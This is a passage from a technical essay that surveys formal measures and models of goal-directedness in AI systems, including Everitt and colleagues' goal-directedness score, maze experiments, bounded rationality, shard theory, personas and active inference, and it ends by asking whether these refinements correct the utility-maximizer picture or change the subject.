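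Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents this way even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues' model reduces to maximization when the error rate is zero, since the agent then always takes a best action. But the probability it assigns to a system being an agent measures the observer's confidence, and can approach 1 even for an agent that makes many mistakes.

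In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by inventing a reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of having come from a reward function, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They treat policies for *sparse* rewards, which are near zero in most situations, as the most goal-directed, because an agent has to look many steps ahead to collect them.

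They also tried the idea on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. They trained one version on mathematics problems with a loss that covered every token, and another with a loss that covered a single random token in each text. A classifier trained to distinguish these versions by their activations also worked on versions trained on a different set of problems. The kind of loss therefore has a detectable effect on the activations, but this is poor evidence about goals, because predicting one random token takes no more foresight than predicting all of them. The measure also doesn't identify maximizers in general. A perfect maximizer of a reward that changes at every step can score low, because its policy doesn't resemble one for a sparse reward.

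### Models that hold back

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm, the model could manage 19 cm, and it actually builds 18 cm, it scores 0.75.

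To estimate $R^*$, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, so a careful model would measure each block several times. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

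The eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a trait of the model and not just of the task. For a model with unlimited ability, a score of 1 would mean that it maximized the result it was asked for. A lower score is harder to interpret because, as Everitt and colleagues note, developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim instead.

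In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate mazes written out as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward the key. Some of those moves would have gone that way by chance, but when a maze had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

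Arghal and colleagues also trained probes that read a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. Such a map could help correct a behavioural measure. If a network's map puts the exit on the left when it is on the right, an observer who sees only the network's moves may mistake a false belief for a weak goal.

### The cost of thinking

A model that takes few measurements can be choosing well if each measurement uses resources. Theories of *bounded rationality* drop the assumption that an agent can decide without using any. Suppose an agent loses $100/n$ through error when it averages $n$ measurements, and each measurement adds 4 to the loss. Its total loss, $100/n + 4n$, is lowest at five measurements. If each measurement adds 25, the agent should take two, and if measurements add nothing, it should never stop.

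A more general model charges the agent for departing from a default. Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability that it takes action $a$ without thinking. It chooses new probabilities $p(a)$ to maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\bar{U}(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The second sum measures how far the new probabilities are from the default, and $1/\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts against utility. In the solution, $p(a)$ is proportional to $p_0(a)\,e^{\beta \bar{U}(a)}$. If the default gives every action the same probability, this is the rule that MEG uses for a single decision, which AI researchers call *Boltzmann rationality*. With $\beta = 2$, such an agent picks a plan with utility 1 over a plan with utility 0 in 88 percent of cases. As thinking takes fewer resources, $\beta$ grows and the agent approaches a maximizer.

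Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this rule allows for noise but not for the systematic errors people make, such as misjudging very small probabilities. In its simple form, the rule also implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which language models violated when Buchanan and Foster offered them an extra portfolio. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer *resource rationality*, which explains biases as reasonable uses of limited time and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the problem that an observer can ascribe any goal to a person if errors may take any form. Resource rationality would help because known limits would determine which errors to expect, so the observer could no longer dismiss every awkward choice as a mistake.

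This approach should suit networks better than people, because engineers know how much computation a network performs and can give it more. If models choose inconsistently because they lack computation, more reasoning should make them more consistent. In the ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning helped most of the models but left many dips, some of which may be noise. Limited computation may explain part of the inconsistency, but nobody has shown that it explains most. Researchers also have to measure the penalty for computation separately from the behaviour, since any number of measurements is optimal under some penalty.

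### More than one utility function

An agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid every sure loss, but describing it takes several utility functions. It prefers one option to another only when all of them rank that option higher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. This is simpler, but it loses too much. Suppose the Fabergé egg has a utility between 3 and 7, and the wedding album one between 4 and 6. The intervals overlap, so the agent has no preference between them, as intended. But the egg with a dollar, between 3.1 and 7.1, also overlaps with the egg alone, so the agent no longer prefers the extra dollar. A set of functions avoids this:

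| | Egg | Egg with a dollar | Album |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function | 3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Another utility function | 7 | 7.1 | 6 |

The two functions agree about the dollar but not the album, so they rank one of the three pairs the same way. The share of pairs that all the functions rank the same way could measure how complete an agent's preferences are. If the functions rank every pair of lotteries the same way, they differ only in scale and zero point, and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

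But each function added to the set can remove predictions. If the set contains a function and its reverse, the agent has no preferences and no choice could refute the description. Researchers therefore have to infer the functions from some of the network's choices and test them on others. They have not yet done this for language models in forced-choice experiments. Cullen and colleagues did train small agents to have no preference between shorter and longer games, so a set of utility functions may describe networks trained to have such gaps in their preferences before it describes ordinary ones.

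### Aims that depend on context

An agent may also lack a fixed preference because what it prefers depends on the situation. For example, a diner may want red wine with meat and white wine with fish. *CP-nets*, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also list as an alternative, record preferences in this conditional form.

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, applies a similar idea to learning. On this theory, reinforcement does not give an agent one overall goal. It strengthens many separate influences on its decisions, and each influence, or shard, becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. GPT-OSS-20B's detours might be an example, if keys in mazes trigger a tendency to collect them even when the exit is all that counts. In a simplified version, let $u_i(o)$ be how strongly shard $i$ favours outcome $o$, and $w_i(c)$ how active it is in context $c$.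 The agent then acts on

$$U_c(o) = \sum_i w_i(c)\,u_i(o)$$

If every shard is equally active in all contexts, the sum is a single utility function. Otherwise the agent can value the same outcome differently from one context to the next. Real shards might also be habits that don't rank outcomes, in which case they would have no utility functions to sum.

A language model's choices can also vary with the character, or *persona*, it adopts. Because it has learned from many people's writing, it can continue a text as many different personas, and developers then train it to favour one. Suppose a prompt leaves three personas equally likely, with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. The model then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. No Thurstonian model fits this cycle. But if the prompt determines which persona the model adopts, a utility function fits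 every choice.

Circular choices therefore don't prove that utilities are absent. Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of cycles, which could mean that one persona usually prevails, or that different personas give the same ranking when outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact.

A theory that allows a new context for every question would fit any behavior, so researchers need to identify the context from the prompt or the activations before they see the choice. Orseau and colleagues add another safeguard by letting a system switch goals at step $t$ with a probability of only $1/(t+1)$, which makes an explanation that needs frequent switches improbable. By this standard, a network with a few stable personas could still count as an agent, but one whose aims changed with every sentence probably would not.

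### Goals as predictions

The accounts so far treat beliefs and goals separately. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, represents both as probability distributions. Levine compares it with utility maximization and calls this kind of agent an "active predictor". The agent's goal is a distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. For example, a creature whose $g$ puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

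An active predictor chooses a policy $\pi$ with a low *expected free energy*:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t)$$

The first sum is the expected surprise of each future observation $x_t$, measured against the goal. The second is how much the agent expects to learn from each observation about the hidden state of the world, $z_t$. Suppose $g$ gives warmth a probability of 0.98 and cold 0.02, so warmth has a surprise of 0.02 and cold 3.91. If the creature ends up warm 90 percent of the time with a coat and 50 percent without, its expected surprise is 0.41 with the coat and 1.97 without.

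If we define utility as $u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$, then minimizing the first sum alone is the same as maximizing expected utility. An active predictor differs because the second sum also rewards information directly. A maximizer values information only for its use in choosing later moves, so information gained from its last move is worth nothing to it. An active predictor will accept an expected surprise of 0.7 instead of 0.5 on its last move if it learns 0.3 more about the world. Levine describes this direct interest in information as a substitute for the planning a maximizer would have to do, one that takes less computation. The theory also allows for limited computation by restricting the agent to beliefs simple enough to calculate with.

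Language models are predictors in one sense, since the first stage of their training lowers their average surprise at human text. That training supplies predictions but no separate $g$. According to Levine, an agent whose goal was its own prediction would look for the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room. So anyone who applies the theory to a trained network has to find $g$ in it, which amounts to finding a utility function, because $\log g$ is one.

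Beliefs may be easier to recover than goals. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that perform nearly as well as possible under many changes to their environment. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and an experimenter gradually changes the chance that a patient has the condition that one treatment cures. The chance at which the agent switches treatments shows how effective it believes each one is. By repeating this process, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of the environment. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the agent's utility function, and it doesn't show whether the agent contains such a model.

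### Leaving the framework behind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to do more than repair utility theory. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out, and that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and that the people affected by the system negotiate those standards. They also suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited task, and predicting AI behavior from its mechanisms and from economic or evolutionary pressures.

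This proposal is about what to build, and it could be right even if networks were nearly perfect maximizers. It changes the subject, because a role describes how a system ought to behave, and we still need to predict when the system won't behave that way. The suggestion to study mechanisms and pressures addresses that problem, but it is a research programme and doesn't yet supply a concept to replace the maximizer.

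In an online discussion in 2026, one writer went further and argued that agency itself is not a natural kind (a category that reflects how the world is divided and not just what interests us). On this view, "agent" summarizes many separate facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions. The summary works well when people apply it to each other but may mislead them about AI. The writer mainly objected that people treat the utility maximizer as the definition of a real agent, so they see every existing agent as defective and expect it to develop toward the ideal. The writer also worried that such descriptions could end up in training data and help bring about the behavior they describe.

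Commenters replied that this was mostly a criticism of utility maximization. One had given talks on agency without mentioning the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and thought the axioms belonged to the theory of rationality. The same commenter said that if scientific usefulness is enough to make something a natural kind, agency qualifies as well as many biological concepts do. Another still found it helpful to think of AI systems as goal-driven when asking how they might go wrong. A third called the maximizer a drastic over-idealization but thought that evolution and reinforcement learning still make agency a natural concept. The writer agreed that the arguments concerned rationality, but suspected that many people assume agents will inevitably try to become rational.

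The commenters are right that the wider notion of goal-directedness still applies to agents that aren't maximizers. The mouse that finds its cheese four times in five is goal-directed to a measurable degree. But its score doesn't imply that it will become more consistent, protect its goal of getting cheese or still have that goal next year, as a maximizer would be predicted to do.

### Correction or change of subject

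The table sets out what each proposal drops and when maximization returns.

| Proposal | What it drops | What comes in degrees | When maximization returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Always taking the best option | How much a goal improves prediction | Competence becomes perfect |
| Everitt and colleagues' score | Unlimited ability | Share of the achievable result | Ability is unlimited and the model uses all of it |
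| Bounded rationality | Free computation | The cost of thinking | The cost falls to zero |
| Several utility functions | Complete preferences | Share of pairs they rank alike | They agree on all lotteries |
| Shards and personas | The same aims in every context | How far aims shift with context | Aims stop shifting |
| Active prediction | Valuing information only for its use | The weight of information | That weight falls to zero |
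| Social roles | Preferences as the foundation | No single scale | It doesn't |

All but the last of these refinements have the form of a correction. Physicists could measure $B$ for a gas and then predict its pressure more accurately, but for networks only the allowance for random error has comparable support. Zhou and Ackerman's Thurstonian fits, which include this allowance, predicted new choices well, though not the quality of the networks' writing.

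The size of a correction matters too. If a change of persona shifts only a few close choices, a single utility function is a good starting point for describing a language model, as the ideal gas law is for a thin gas. If it reverses the model's ranking of important outcomes, most of the predictive power comes from the supposed correction. Researchers could test this by fitting one utility function to a model's choices under one persona and checking how well it predicts choices under others. They could then add the allowances for context, computation and gaps one at a time to see how much each improves the prediction of new choices.
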